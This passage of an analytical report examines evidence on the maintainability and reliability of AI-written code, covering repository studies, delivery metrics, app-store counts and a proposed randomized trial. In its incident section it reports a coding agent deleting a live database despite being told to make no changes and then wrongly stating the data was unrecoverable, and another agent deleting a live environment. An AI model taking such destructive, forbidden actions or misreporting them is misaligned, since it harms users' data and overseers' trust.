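Two studies also report different results on whether agents maintain their own code, but both can be true because they cover different work. Sawada and colleagues counted all later commits to files that agents had created, over many months, and found that people made 83% of them. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted only direct repairs to agent pull requests in the first 30 days, and found that the same agent made 70% of the verified fixes. In the Rahman data, people made 88% of the commits that changed agent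 code, and when an agent did make the change, it was nearly always the one that had written the code.

Some of those early repairs are better described as continuing unfinished work. When Devin changed its own code, it typically did so within three days of the merge. Rahman and colleagues read 20 of these commits, and 14 continued the original task or moved on to the next in a series. Copilot usually changed its own code after about six weeks, and 14 of the 20 Copilot commits they read were for later maintenance. Counting a project as finished at the merge leaves out the time Devin spent completing its work.

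Studies that identify agents by account probably overstate the human share of repairs, because Codex commits its work under the developer's name and almost never signs it. Xia and Miller counted signed commits as agent work, using data that run into 2026. They found that agents made nearly half of the changes to agent-written lines, including nearly half of the bug fixes, which may be closer to current practice. People still made more than half of the fixes, so a team that adopts agents should still plan for its developers to do a lot of the maintenance.

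### A procedure for a survival study

Rahman and colleagues turned their results into a checklist. A team can use it to design a study or to question one that a vendor cites:

1. Follow each line through moves and renames, confirm every change in the project's history, and repeat the analysis with a second tracker.
2. Leave out third-party and generated files. With them included, 47% of human lines had changed, compared with 25% without them, mostly because of one bundled file. Follow every line instead of a sample, and report results both per line and per pull request.
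3. Separate real changes from cosmetic ones. Nearly a fifth of the edits to lines altered only the spacing.
4. Sort commits by purpose with language models, check the labels against a sample labelled by hand, and have a person read the commits on which the models disagree. Where only two of three models agreed, they were right about half the time.
5. Compare agent and human code within the same projects. Report how many projects contain both, and the smallest difference the study could have detected.
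6. Cluster the errors by project, and test the results against shuffled labels.
7. State how long the study followed the code and which pull requests that rule excludes. When Rahman and colleagues required eight months of data, they lost 62% of Devin's lines, and its hazard ratio went from 0.90 to 1.70.
8. When reporting who maintains the code, say what counts as maintenance, over what period, and how the study recognises an agent.
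9. Check whether the hazard ratio changes over time. If it does, report it separately for each period.
10. Publish the results of every reasonable combination of methods.

A team with one repository can't follow the fifth and sixth steps properly, and its figures may be misleading. In one project in the Rahman data, 93% of the lines written by people had changed, compared with 17% of those written by supervised agents. In another, 73% of the agents' lines had changed and 1% of the human ones, but there were only 30 agent lines. Before drawing a conclusion, a team should read the commits behind its figures, since one or two may account for most of the difference.

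### Weaknesses the studies share

Some of the "human" code was written with AI. Rahman and colleagues examined 200 pull requests labelled as human and estimate that 5.5% showed signs of AI that the dataset had missed. Code that a developer generates in an editor and commits without a signature leaves no sign, so the true share is higher. This mislabelling makes the two groups more alike and tends to hide real differences in either direction.

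Agents may also get easier work. Developers often give them small, clearly described tasks, and nobody has measured how difficult the tasks in these studies were. The supervised agents' lines were more often in new files and test files, where code tends to last longer whoever wrote it. The supervised agents' advantage remained after adjusting for this in the analysis that ignored cosmetic changes, but a file's type is a poor measure of how hard the task was. Maintainers also reject agents' pull requests more often than people's, so these studies, which follow only merged code, track the agents' better work.

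All six studies used public projects, often popular ones. A company's billing system has different reviewers, deadlines and consequences of failure. A history of code changes also can't show whether any fault reached customers. Four of the studies (Rahman, Sawada, Kraishan and Takerngsaksiri) drew on the same collection of pull requests, AIDev, so their agreement on a point is weaker evidence than agreement across four separate samples.

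The AIDev pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the code came from much weaker agents than those available now. Even Xia and Miller's data cover only 13 months. In software that people use for ten years, some design mistakes won't cause trouble until long after the periods these studies cover.

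## Counting releases, failures and repairs in production

Public code histories show repairs, but they rarely show whether customers ran into the fault or how long they waited for a fix. Companies have that information in their deployment and incident records but publish little of it, so most of the evidence comes from app-store counts, surveys and firms that sell tools for measuring engineering teams.

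### The search for new software

If AI has made many developers much faster, there should be much more software. Judge (2025), in *Where's the Shovelware?*, checked release counts and found no surge. (Shovelware is software produced in bulk with little care for quality.) Judge, a programmer, had believed that AI made him about 25% faster. Then he read METR's trial, in which developers were slower with AI but thought they were faster. He timed his own work, but the difference between working with and without AI wasn't statistically significant, and he would have needed another four months of data to tell.

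Release counts are a useful check because they don't depend on developers' impressions of their own speed, but they lag behind the tools. Searls (2025), in *I've got your shovelware right here*, objected that much of Judge's data ended around March or April 2025, just as the tools became useful. Practical coding agents were only starting to arrive then, so Judge's counts mostly covered the period of code-completion and chat tools.

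New app releases have since surged, at least in Apple's App Store. According to estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, cited in *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* (Sellers, 2026), new apps rose 30% in 2025, to about 600,000, then doubled year on year in the first half of 2026, to about 560,000. These figures imply roughly 280,000 in the first half of 2025 and 320,000 in the second, so most of the acceleration came after Judge wrote. The estimates don't show how developers built the apps, but it is hard to think of anything other than AI tools that would have doubled releases so quickly.

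Judge's argument was reasonable in 2025, but it no longer counts against the claim that AI helps people release software. M4v3R's point about projects that would otherwise never get done also looks stronger.

### Releases without users or updates

Release counts include apps that nobody opens and apps that their developers abandon the next day. Mendes (2026), in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*, reports that downloads rose by just 2% while new releases doubled. TechSpot goes further in the headline of *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps*, saying that no one is downloading the new apps. Total downloads can't establish that, because they include downloads of older apps, which may have lost users to the new ones. Separate download figures for apps released in 2026 would show whether the claim is true.

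There is even less data on upkeep. *App Store 2026 in numbers* (2026), by the small app developer Obelisk Club, covers 178,637 apps that appeared in the store's top charts after 9 October 2026. Of these, 20.3% had gone at least a year without an update, and 9.8% had gone more than three years. Charting apps are probably better maintained than the rest. More importantly, an app released in 2026 can't yet have gone a year without an update, so the figures don't cover the surge. A fair comparison won't be possible until mid-2027 at the earliest. Even then, a missing update could mean either that the developer has lost interest or that the app still works and needs no changes.

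App stores also leave out most professional work, such as Quigley's billing feature. Inside a company, the nearest thing to a release is a deployment, which puts a new version of the software into use. Two firms that sell engineering measurement tools disagree about whether deployments are rising. Reock's *State of AI Impact in Engineering*, which covers more than 500 customers of the firm DX in the second quarter of 2026, found double-digit growth in deployments in most groups of companies. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* found that deployments per week fell by about 11% as teams adopted AI, although only about a tenth of its dataset included this measure. The two firms have different customers and cover different periods, so both figures could be correct.

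### Failure rate, recovery time and rework

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, has studied how organisations deliver software for more than a decade, and many companies use its measures. Harvey, in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, defines three that concern failures:

- Change failure rate is the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, usually a rollback to the previous version or an urgent fix.
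- Failed deployment recovery time is how long it takes to recover from such a deployment.
- Deployment rework rate is the share of deployments that nobody planned and that happened because of an incident in production.

Suppose the owner of the delivery program deploys 20 times in three months. One deployment breaks the checkout, and she restores the old version in 40 minutes. Her change failure rate is 5%, and her recovery time is 40 minutes. Two of the 20 deployments are unplanned repairs, one for the checkout and one for the refunds to islanders, so her rework rate is 10%.

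The refund fault went unnoticed for a week, so nobody intervened immediately. On a strict reading, it therefore counts only towards the rework rate, not the change failure rate. Poor maintainability tends to produce faults of this kind, where someone changes one copy of a rule and misses the other. A team that tracks only its change failure rate could easily miss them.

Recovery time is also an incomplete measure. The critic on Hacker News asked about both supportability and whether the keeper could find the bug. A short recovery time is a good sign of the first but not the second, because a rollback can restore service in minutes even if nobody understands the fault.

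Harvey advises teams to apply these measures to one application at a time, because combining results from very different systems can mislead. Most published research on AI, however, combines results from thousands of systems.

### DORA's surveys

DORA (2024) surveyed technology workers early that year and estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% reduction in delivery stability and a 1.5% reduction in throughput, the speed and volume of delivery. Both the adoption and delivery figures came from survey answers, with adoption based on how much people said they relied on AI for tasks such as writing code and tests. Stability was a combined score, so the result doesn't mean that deployments failed 7.2% more often.

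The same people reported that code quality was 3.4% higher and code complexity 1.8% lower for each 25% increase in adoption. DORA was surprised that better code went with worse delivery. It suggested that AI lets people write more code in the same time, which makes each change larger and so more likely to cause problems. The survey didn't test this explanation, but later records fit it. Reock found that pull requests had nearly doubled in size over roughly the period when AI use took off, and Faros found a 51% increase.

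DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 people in June and July 2025 for its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). This time, higher AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability. DORA also checked whether AI reduced the harm from instability, for instance by making repairs so quick that failures matter less, and found no evidence that it did. Unstable delivery was still associated with worse products and more burnout.

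Subtracting one year's results from the other's would be a mistake because DORA changed how it measures adoption and, as Harvey told TechTarget, expressed the 2025 effects in standard deviations rather than percentages. The new adoption score also includes how much people trust AI's output. Developers whose AI code works well will probably trust it more, which would make adoption look beneficial even if using AI more had no effect. The link with instability appeared despite that bias, so it deserves more weight than the favourable results.

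Each survey was taken at a single point in time, and respondents judged their own teams. Teams that rely heavily on AI may also differ from others in ways that DORA didn't record. As of early December, DORA does not appear to have published an annual report for 2026. *AI is an Amplifier* (Harvey, 2026), a conference talk that InfoQ released in October, still presents the 2025 findings.

### Code that seems easier to read and riskier to change

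DX's report is more recent and combines automatic records with surveys. Between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, its maintainability score rose by 3.8% and its change confidence score fell by 6.1%. Both scores are based on developers' answers about how easy the code is to understand and modify (maintainability) and whether they trust that their changes won't break anything (change confidence).

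Reock thinks AI helps developers understand the code in front of them, even as they trust what they ship less. If so, that would explain the split, and the maintainability score may reflect how easily developers can change the code with an assistant's help, rather than the code itself. If an agent can explain a confusing function on request, developers may rate the function as easier to modify even though nobody has improved it. They do benefit, as long as the agent explains the code correctly. Confidence could also have fallen because each change had become larger.

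The automatic records are mixed. At some companies, change failure rates rose or fell by up to three percentage points. The industry benchmark is 4%, so a change of that size would take a typical company to 7% or 1%. Reock says the swings existed before AI but have become larger.

Chance could explain part of this at small companies. A team that deploys 50 times a quarter with a true failure rate of 4% will average two failures a quarter. In about 27% of quarters, it will have either none or at least four, so its measured rate will be 0% or at least 8%.

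Recovery times also became longer, although developers rated themselves slightly better at debugging problems in production. When records and impressions differ, the records are usually better evidence of what customers experienced. But easy failures may have become rarer, and a larger share of hard ones would lengthen the typical recovery even if developers had improved.

In one survey, about 57% of engineering time went to new features rather than maintenance and other upkeep in late 2025, and 58% in the first half of 2026. This share should have fallen if AI-written code were already creating a very large amount of repair work, and it could have risen if AI had made maintenance much faster. A year is too short to rule out either effect over the life of a system.

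DX sells the platform that collects these figures, all the companies in the sample are its customers, and its report repeatedly refers readers to the product's features. The report also has no control group because, Reock explains, more than 90% of developers now use AI, which leaves too few non-users for a useful comparison. The changes occurred as AI use deepened, but something else may have caused them.

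### Counting failures when there are more changes

A company can have more failures because each change is riskier, because it makes more changes, or both:

failures = number of changes × failure rate

In 2025, Faros reported that developers on teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests. Suppose a company goes from 1,000 changes a year to 1,980 and its failure rate rises from 5% to 6%:

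| | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 1,000 | 1,980 | +98% |
| Failure rate | 5% | 6% | +20% |
| Failures | 50 | about 119 | +138% |

The failure rate rose by one point while the number of failures more than doubled, so an advocate and a sceptic could each cite an accurate figure. The rate is the better measure of how risky a typical change is, but the total matters more to customers and on-call staff. To keep failures at 50, the company would have to cut its failure rate to about 2.5%.

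If the failure rate stays the same, twice as many changes produce twice as many failures for engineers to handle. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the growth in merged changes led Spotify to review its quality and reliability controls, including testing, monitoring and its capacity to roll changes back.

The failure rate also depends on the size of each change. If the changes in the table also became 50% larger, a 6% failure rate would amount to about 4% per change of the old size, which is lower than the original 5%. A team can also halve its apparent failure rate by splitting every change in two, so comparing rates requires knowing what counts as one change.

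### The claim that incidents per pull request rose 242%

Many articles about AI and code quality repeat that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, and often add that monthly incidents rose by about 60% (the exact figure is 57.9%). Both figures come from Faros, which analysed two years of records from 22,000 developers in about 4,000 teams.

Faros's two incident figures are hard to reconcile. Monthly incidents grew by a factor of 1.579 and incidents per pull request by a factor of 3.427. If both figures describe the same teams, the number of pull requests must have fallen by 54% (1.579 ÷ 3.427 ≈ 0.46). But Faros also reports that each developer merged 16.2% more pull requests, so about 60% of the developers would have had to leave for the total to fall that far. With a constant number of developers, incidents per pull request would have risen by about 36% (1.579 ÷ 1.162 ≈ 1.36).

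The method offers two possible explanations. Faros included a measure if it had data from at least six companies, so the figures may come from different groups of teams. It also calculated a percentage change for each team before combining them, and a few teams with very few pull requests can then have a huge effect. Two invented teams show how:

| | Team A | Team B | Both teams pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
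| Pull requests | 100 → 25 | 100 → 200 | 200 → 225 (+12.5%) |
| Incidents | 4 → 4 | 4 → 8 | 8 → 12 (+50%) |
| Incidents per 100 pull requests | 4 → 16 (+300%) | 4 → 4 (no change) | 4 → 5.3 (+33%) |

In the last row, the average of the teams' own changes is +150%, although the pooled rate rose by only a third. Faros hasn't published figures for individual teams, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened. Faros also writes in one place that incidents themselves have tripled, but its own count of monthly incidents contradicts this.

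Faros' figures for bugs are more consistent. Bugs per developer rose by 54% and bugs per pull request by 28.7%, which together imply about 20% more pull requests per developer, close to the 16.2% Faros reports. But the average pull request grew by 51.3%. Dividing bugs per pull request by pull request size gives a rough estimate, which suggests that bugs per changed line fell by about 15%. Faros says it has yet to examine whether larger pull requests account for most of the decline in quality.

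Even a corrected figure wouldn't isolate the effect of AI. Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. The high-use quarters will usually be later, so growth in customers or better recording of incidents would also count as an effect of AI. Faros reported only the measures that correlated significantly with AI use, so readers can't see which outcomes stayed the same. Faros also sells a product for managing the problems it describes.

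Faros and DORA disagree on whether good engineering practices protect teams from deterioration when they adopt AI. DORA argues that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses, while Faros found the same deterioration in teams that had strong practices before AI. Faros attributes the difference to DORA's use of surveys, since developers may feel productive before they see the consequences. This explanation is plausible, but Faros' trouble with its own incident ratio is a reason to wait for a better test before accepting it.

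Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* lists the 242.7% without mentioning the conflict and wrongly says that the defect rate per developer rose from 9% to 54%. The 9% and 54% are separate increases in bugs per developer, from Faros reports with different samples. It is reasonable to conclude that incidents rose as these teams adopted AI, probably by more than their output of pull requests did, but the 242.7% is too uncertain to quote as the size of the effect.

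### What AI did in particular incidents

Totals also don't show what role AI played in each failure. A failure may come from a fault in AI-written code, from an agent directly damaging a running system, or from something unrelated to AI. Only faults in the code are direct evidence about maintainability.

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Lemkin was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no further changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent also wrote that the data could not be recovered, but a rollback restored them. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

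This was a serious failure of an AI tool, but it provides almost no evidence about the code the agent had written, because the same command would have destroyed the data behind a well-designed program too. The remedy was to limit what the agent could access and to keep a working backup, much as a production readiness review would require.

The Amazon cases show how hard it can be to agree on a cause. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption to one of the company's cloud services in December 2025, after it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, saying that an engineer had broader access than intended and that any other tool could have caused the same interruption. Both accounts may be accurate, since narrower permissions would have prevented the interruption, but a person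 with the same access might have hesitated before deleting a live environment. When the newspaper linked AI-assisted changes to further outages in March, Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code, but outsiders don't have the records to check either side's claims.

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. Many people suspected AI. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that its own outage did not stem from AI. At least one outage did have an indirect connection to AI. The director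 of national intelligence attributed the security agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found, which is very different from AI having written the faulty code. The fact that these outages happened close together is not a good reason to count them all against AI-written code.

Well-documented production failures traced to AI-written lines are harder to find. The undefined variable that an agent left in Firecrawl for 42 days is a clear fault in the code, but Liu and colleagues didn't measure its effect on users. Companies seldom publish which tool wrote the failing lines, and many don't record it.

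### What an incident record needs

The delivery program shows how recording only whether AI was involved in a deployment can mislead. The freelancer's change triggered the refund fault, so if he wrote it by hand, the fault would be attributed to a person. But an agent had added the second copy of the rules months earlier, and the owner had accepted it. Tracing the fault to its sources would require the history of both pieces of code.

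A useful record would contain at least these fields:

| Field | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Effect | What failed, who was affected, and how badly |
| Times | When the fault entered production, when someone noticed, when service returned, and when someone found the cause |
| Trigger | The deployment, command or outside event that set off the failure |
| Origin of the code | Who or what wrote the faulty lines and any older code that contributed, with the tool, model version and date |
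| Live actions | Any command an agent ran on the running system, its permissions, and whether a person approved it |
| Checks | Who reviewed the change, which tests ran, and which test would have caught the fault |
| Size and purpose | How many lines and files changed, and why |
| Repair | Whether the team rolled back or fixed the code, who found the cause, and whether they used AI |
| Judgment | How AI contributed, if it did, with "unknown" as a permitted answer |

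Recording the times separately shows whether a team understood the fault or only restored the old version. The model version should be recorded too, because a fault from 2024 may be weak evidence about current agents. A team should fill in the code's origin from its commit records as it works, because developers who try to remember months later may blame AI for code they dislike.

To compare failure rates, the team also needs the origin, size and purpose of the changes that didn't fail. Reock reports that AI now writes 52.7% of the code at DX's customers. At a company with that share, AI would have written the faulty lines in about half of the incidents even if its code were no more likely to fail than code that people wrote.

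## Designing a study that would settle the question

Even a complete incident record can't show what would have happened if the same team had built the same software with different tools. To find out, researchers have to assign the tools at random and then follow the software until its maintainers have had to change and repair it. None of the studies described so far does both.

### What to measure

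The quantity that matters to whoever pays for the software is its lifetime cost:

lifetime cost = building + later changes + repairs + failures

Each term includes people's time and the bill for AI tools. The cost of a failure is whatever the company and its users lose while the software is down or wrong, such as the refunds that the delivery program's island customers didn't get.

The comparison is fair only if both versions do the same job equally reliably. Otherwise a team could cut its costs by leaving out features or ignoring bugs, and a project that its maintainers abandoned after a month would appear to cost the least. The cost of an abandoned project should include the cost of replacing it.

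### How much more maintenance can cost before the saving is gone

Suppose building the first release accounts for 30% of lifetime cost, and AI cuts that part by 30.7%, the median time saving that Borg and colleagues observed. That saves 0.30 × 30.7%, or 9.21% of the total. The other 70% is spent after the first release, so a 13.2% rise in later costs (9.21 ÷ 70) cancels the saving. In general, if building's share of lifetime cost is b and AI cuts its cost by a fraction s, the break-even rise in later costs is s × b ÷ (1 − b).

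The 13.2% is a net figure. If AI-written code makes changes 25% slower but the maintainers' own AI tools offset most of that, only the remaining slowdown counts. Borg's trial did not rule out a 22% increase in the time to extend the code, so it doesn't show whether the slowdown is above or below the break-even point.

The 70% share is an old figure that Rahman and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still take from the software economist Barry Boehm. *Estimating Software Maintenance* (Mukhija, 2003) reproduces figures that Boehm published in 1981. In a few large organisations, maintenance took between 60% (General Telephone and Electronics) and 75% (General Motors) of the cost of software over ten years. The 487 data-processing installations in a broader survey, also in Boehm's book, split their effort 47 to 53 between development and maintenance. *Characteristics of application software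 maintenance*, a 1978 survey of 69 organisations by Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins, mentions shares as high as 75–80% but calls them "rough estimates".

Shape of Code's *Average maintenance/development cost ratio is less than one* (2017) disputes the usual figure. Using data on IBM mainframe software, it estimates that an average application costs 0.81 times as much to maintain as to develop, which makes maintenance about 45% of the total. The break-even point depends heavily on which share is right:

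| Basis for the share | Building | Maintenance | Saving on the total | Break-even rise in maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm, General Motors | 25% | 75% | 7.7% | 10.2% |
| The usual figure | 30% | 70% | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Boehm, 487 installations | 47% | 53% | 14.4% | 27.2% |
| Shape of Code, IBM software | 55% | 45% | 17.0% | 37.9% |

Shape of Code also explains why the higher shares seem right to so many programmers. Most applications are retired young, so those still in maintenance are mainly the long-lived ones. About half of those will cost more than five times as much to maintain as they did to develop. When maintenance costs five times as much as development, the break-even rise is only 6.1%. The estimate assumes that maintenance costs the same every year, which may not be true.

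Some larger figures include the cost of running systems as well as changing their code. For example, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that federal agencies typically spend about 80% of their IT budgets on operating and maintaining existing systems.

In Boehm's survey, fixing faults took only 21.7% of maintenance effort, while enhancements for users took 41.8%. If AI-written code made only repairs harder, they would have to take about 61% more effort to cancel the saving in the 70% case. A trial therefore has to include adding features as well as fixing faults.

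### What went wrong when METR repeated its speed trial

METR's trials measured speed, but anyone planning a maintenance trial can learn from them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers completed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. The developers described each task and forecast how long it would take with and without AI before a simulated coin toss determined whether AI was allowed. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would save 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%.

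The forecasts were useful even though they were wrong about AI. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, and they showed that chance had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Adjusting for difficulty reduced the difference between the groups from 34% to 19%. Defining tasks before random assignment also helped, because AI can change how much people do. Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, although this could be chance.

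Most participants followed the rules. Screen recordings showed AI use in only three of the 54 tasks where it was forbidden. But one developer said afterwards that they probably wouldn't join another such study, because they didn't want to give up AI for half their work.

By the next trial, which began in August 2025, that reluctance was common. METR (2026) reported on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial were now an estimated 18% faster with AI (interval 38% faster to 9% slower), and 47 new ones were 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). METR considers these results unreliable, and probably too low, for several reasons:

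- More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.
- Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.
- Some were less likely to finish a task if the toss went against AI. One finished none of them.
- Some worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken.

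A trial can miss most of an effect if developers withhold tasks from it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. An agent would cut five of them to two hours each and make no difference to the rest, saving 40 hours out of 100. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks the agent speeds up, the measured saving is eight hours out of 60, or 13%.

Researchers cannot fully correct for tasks that never entered the data. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a 6% time saving across the whole sample, and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. A rough adjustment that assumed half of the work was missing, and deliberately favoured large effects, gave 20%.

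A maintenance trial could be biased in AI's favour if developers leave out tasks they refuse to do by hand. These are probably the tasks they would delegate almost entirely to AI, and so understand least. Leaving them out could make AI-assisted code look easier to maintain than it is.

### Tools that change during the study

The coding tools a company uses can change within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one software company for two years. Its developers had Cursor until the company dropped it in February 2026, Claude Code from July 2025, and in-house agents near the end, so a before-and-after comparison there covers several tools.

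A coding tool can change every week while keeping the same name. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model its tools and selects the text it receives. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (Baltes and Treude, 2026) cites a study of five harnesses that had between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. Over 35 releases of one harness, Qwen Code, the text processed per task rose by about 70% with the same model, but the agent solved no more tasks. Yet of the 325 published experiments Baltes and Treude examined, only 15 gave the exact version of every harness and five gave the dates of the runs.

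They recommend that researchers use one exact release of an open-source harness throughout an experiment. In a maintenance trial, this matters most while developers build the software. The trial can enrol a new batch of projects every few months with the latest release, which would show whether the result still holds for newer tools. The people who later maintain the code can use any current tools, as long as both groups get the same ones.

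### Comparing tools instead of banning them

METR lists several ways to fix its design. Shorter experiments with better pay might persuade more people to accept the rules. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop them from choosing which to submit. Assigning each developer to one condition for all their work would also help with that, but it would deter even more of the people who rely on AI.

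METR is also considering questionnaires, which avoid the compliance problem but depend on people's impressions. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI made their work 2 times as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

A simpler remedy is to let everyone use AI but vary the kind. Balepur and colleagues chose a restricted chatbot for their comparison group partly because people in studies that forbid AI often use it anyway. Most teams now have to decide how much to delegate, and this design answers that question directly. It can't show how either tool compares with writing code by hand, but a smaller third group could if researchers paid well for short projects done without AI.

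Companies can also stagger a rollout. If a company plans to give 40 teams a new agent, it can randomly choose which ten get it each quarter. No team loses a tool, every team gets the new one within a year, and the teams still waiting serve as the comparison group. After the last team has access, researchers can still follow the code each team wrote while waiting.

Large firms have accepted random assignment before. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, which found an average productivity gain of 26%. Randomising whole firms is much harder. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) considers it generally infeasible and instead studies how Copilot spread through 5,414 firms, where developers had to wait for legal, security and purchasing departments to approve it. If those firms shared their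 repair records, researchers could use the same delays to study maintenance. Such delays are better evidence than adoption dates that projects chose themselves, as in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, but weaker evidence than random assignment.

### A trial that lasts a year

A study that combines these remedies would compare projects where developers may use coding agents with projects where they may use only completion and chat tools that can't edit files.

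1. **Enrol projects before assigning tools.** Each needs a written specification, acceptance tests that the developers won't see, and a forecast of the building time. The developers must agree to accept either result of the draw.
2. **Assign whole projects at random,** within groups of similar size, language and company. Assigning single features would provide more cases, but features share code. If an agent wrote the delivery program's refund form and a person wrote its checkout, a fault caused by their two copies of the charging rules would belong to neither group.
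3. **Build to the same standard.** Building ends when the hidden tests pass and a reviewer who doesn't know the group would merge the code. Record the hours and the AI bill, including any rework after review.
4. **Freeze a copy of that release.** The live version carries on, and the team records its later changes and failures using the post-merge checklist and the incident fields described earlier.
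5. **Return after 6 and 12 months.** Keepers work on separate copies of the frozen release, fixing planted faults and adding features that real users have asked for since. Spread five faults per project over the two visits.
6. **Vary the keeper and the tools.** Assign each task at random to the author or to a newcomer, with AI allowed or forbidden. A few hours without AI should be easier to enforce than months of it.
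7. **Record four outcomes:** the time taken, any regressions, recovery (when service returned and when the keeper found the cause), and whether the keeper gave up.
8. **Analyse every project in its original group,** even if its developers broke the rules or never finished. Leaving those out would bring back the selection that troubled METR. A repair that reaches the time limit counts as taking at least that long.

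As in the test for authors, the tasks done without AI measure how much a team depends on its AI tools. The time taken on tasks done with AI is the better guide to maintenance cost.

Planting comparable faults in different programs is difficult. Whoever plants them should follow a written recipe, such as moving a boundary in one of the specified rules, and shouldn't know which group each program belongs to. Planting faults also misses some of the most expensive ones. Mukhija reports that maintainers can't reproduce about 10% of the faults that customers describe, and that finding those can cost ten times as much. In this trial, only the live version's records would capture them.

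The frozen copy is the code as it was first released, so it can't show damage that builds up over dozens of changes. Evidence of that damage also has to come from the live version.

### How many projects the trial needs

Repair times vary by multiples, with one fault taking ten minutes and another taking a day, so researchers usually compare their logarithms. Suppose the trial should detect repairs that take 15% longer in the agent group. It uses the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning that it would detect a true difference of that size four times out of five. Suppose also that the logarithm of repair time has a standard deviation (SD) of 0.7, so that a repair one SD slower than typical takes about twice as long. If every repair were independent, each group would need

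2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.7² ÷ (log 1.15)² ≈ 394 repairs

where 1.96 comes from the significance level, 0.84 from the power, and the logarithm is the natural one.

Repairs in the same project aren't independent, because a confusing codebase slows all of them. With five repairs per project and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the required number of repairs grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8. Each group then needs about 709 repairs, or 142 projects, so the whole trial needs 284 projects.

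These inputs are illustrative, and the answer changes a good deal with them:

| Increase to detect | SD of log time | Independent repairs per group | Projects per group, five repairs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.7 | 112 | 41 |
| 15% | 0.62 | 309 | 112 |
| 15% | 0.7 | 394 | 142 |
| 13.2% | 0.7 | 501 | 181 |

The 0.62 is roughly what the width of METR's 2025 interval implies after adjusting for forecasts, which is a good reason to collect them. METR's trial could reliably have detected only differences of about 25% or more. The last row is the break-even rise from the 70% case. Showing that agents are harmless by that standard takes the same number of projects, because if the true difference is zero, the interval has to be narrow enough to exclude a 13.2% increase.

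Adding projects helps more than adding repairs. With ten repairs per project instead of five, each group would still need 111 projects. Detecting a difference in the effect between keepers with and without AI would take nearly twice as many repairs as detecting an average effect of the same size. The plan should therefore name the average effect over all keepers as the main result.

Regressions are rarer, so the trial would measure them less precisely. According to Mukhija, about 7% of repairs in America introduce a new fault on average. If that were the rate in the comparison group, a trial with 142 projects per group could reliably detect a rise to about 13%, but not to 10%.

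A trial this large would be expensive. Mukhija also reports an average of about eight repairs per person per month. At that rate, the 1,420 repairs alone would take nearly 15 person-years, although planted faults should be quicker to repair than real ones. No single company is likely to pay for that, but several could share the cost. The projects would also be real work they wanted done anyway.

### Agreeing on the verdict in advance

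The researchers should publish their criteria before randomisation begins, since both sides will otherwise find something in the results to support them. Sceptics could wrongly claim vindication from a statistically significant 5% increase in repair time when building had become 30% cheaper, and advocates could do the same with a result of "no significant difference" when the confidence interval ran up to a 40% increase.

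The criteria have to specify how long the software will last. Suppose a year of maintenance costs a quarter as much as building the software by hand, and AI saves 30.7% of the building cost. The break-even rise in maintenance costs is then about 61% for software that lasts two years, 25% for five years and 12% for ten. If maintenance cost 20% more, agents would save money on five-year software but lose money on ten-year software. The trial should use its own measured saving, because the saving from agents over chat tools may be very different from 30.7%.

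For each of those lifetimes, the trial would project the difference in total cost, with a 95% interval:

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The whole interval shows lower cost with agents, and regressions and abandonment stay within limits set in advance | The advocates are right for software of that lifetime |
| The whole interval shows higher cost with agents | The sceptics are right for software of that lifetime |
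| The interval includes no difference | The trial hasn't settled it, whatever the average shows |
| Cost is lower, but authors who used agents find clearly fewer faults when working without AI | The critic is right about understanding and wrong about cost, as long as the tools remain available |

The study should also report newcomers' results separately. If agents save money only while the original author stays, a company with high staff turnover should expect a smaller benefit or none.

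### A cheaper version for one team

A single team can run a small version of this study in about six months. Unlike in the handover test described earlier, the team assigns the tools at random before anyone writes the code.

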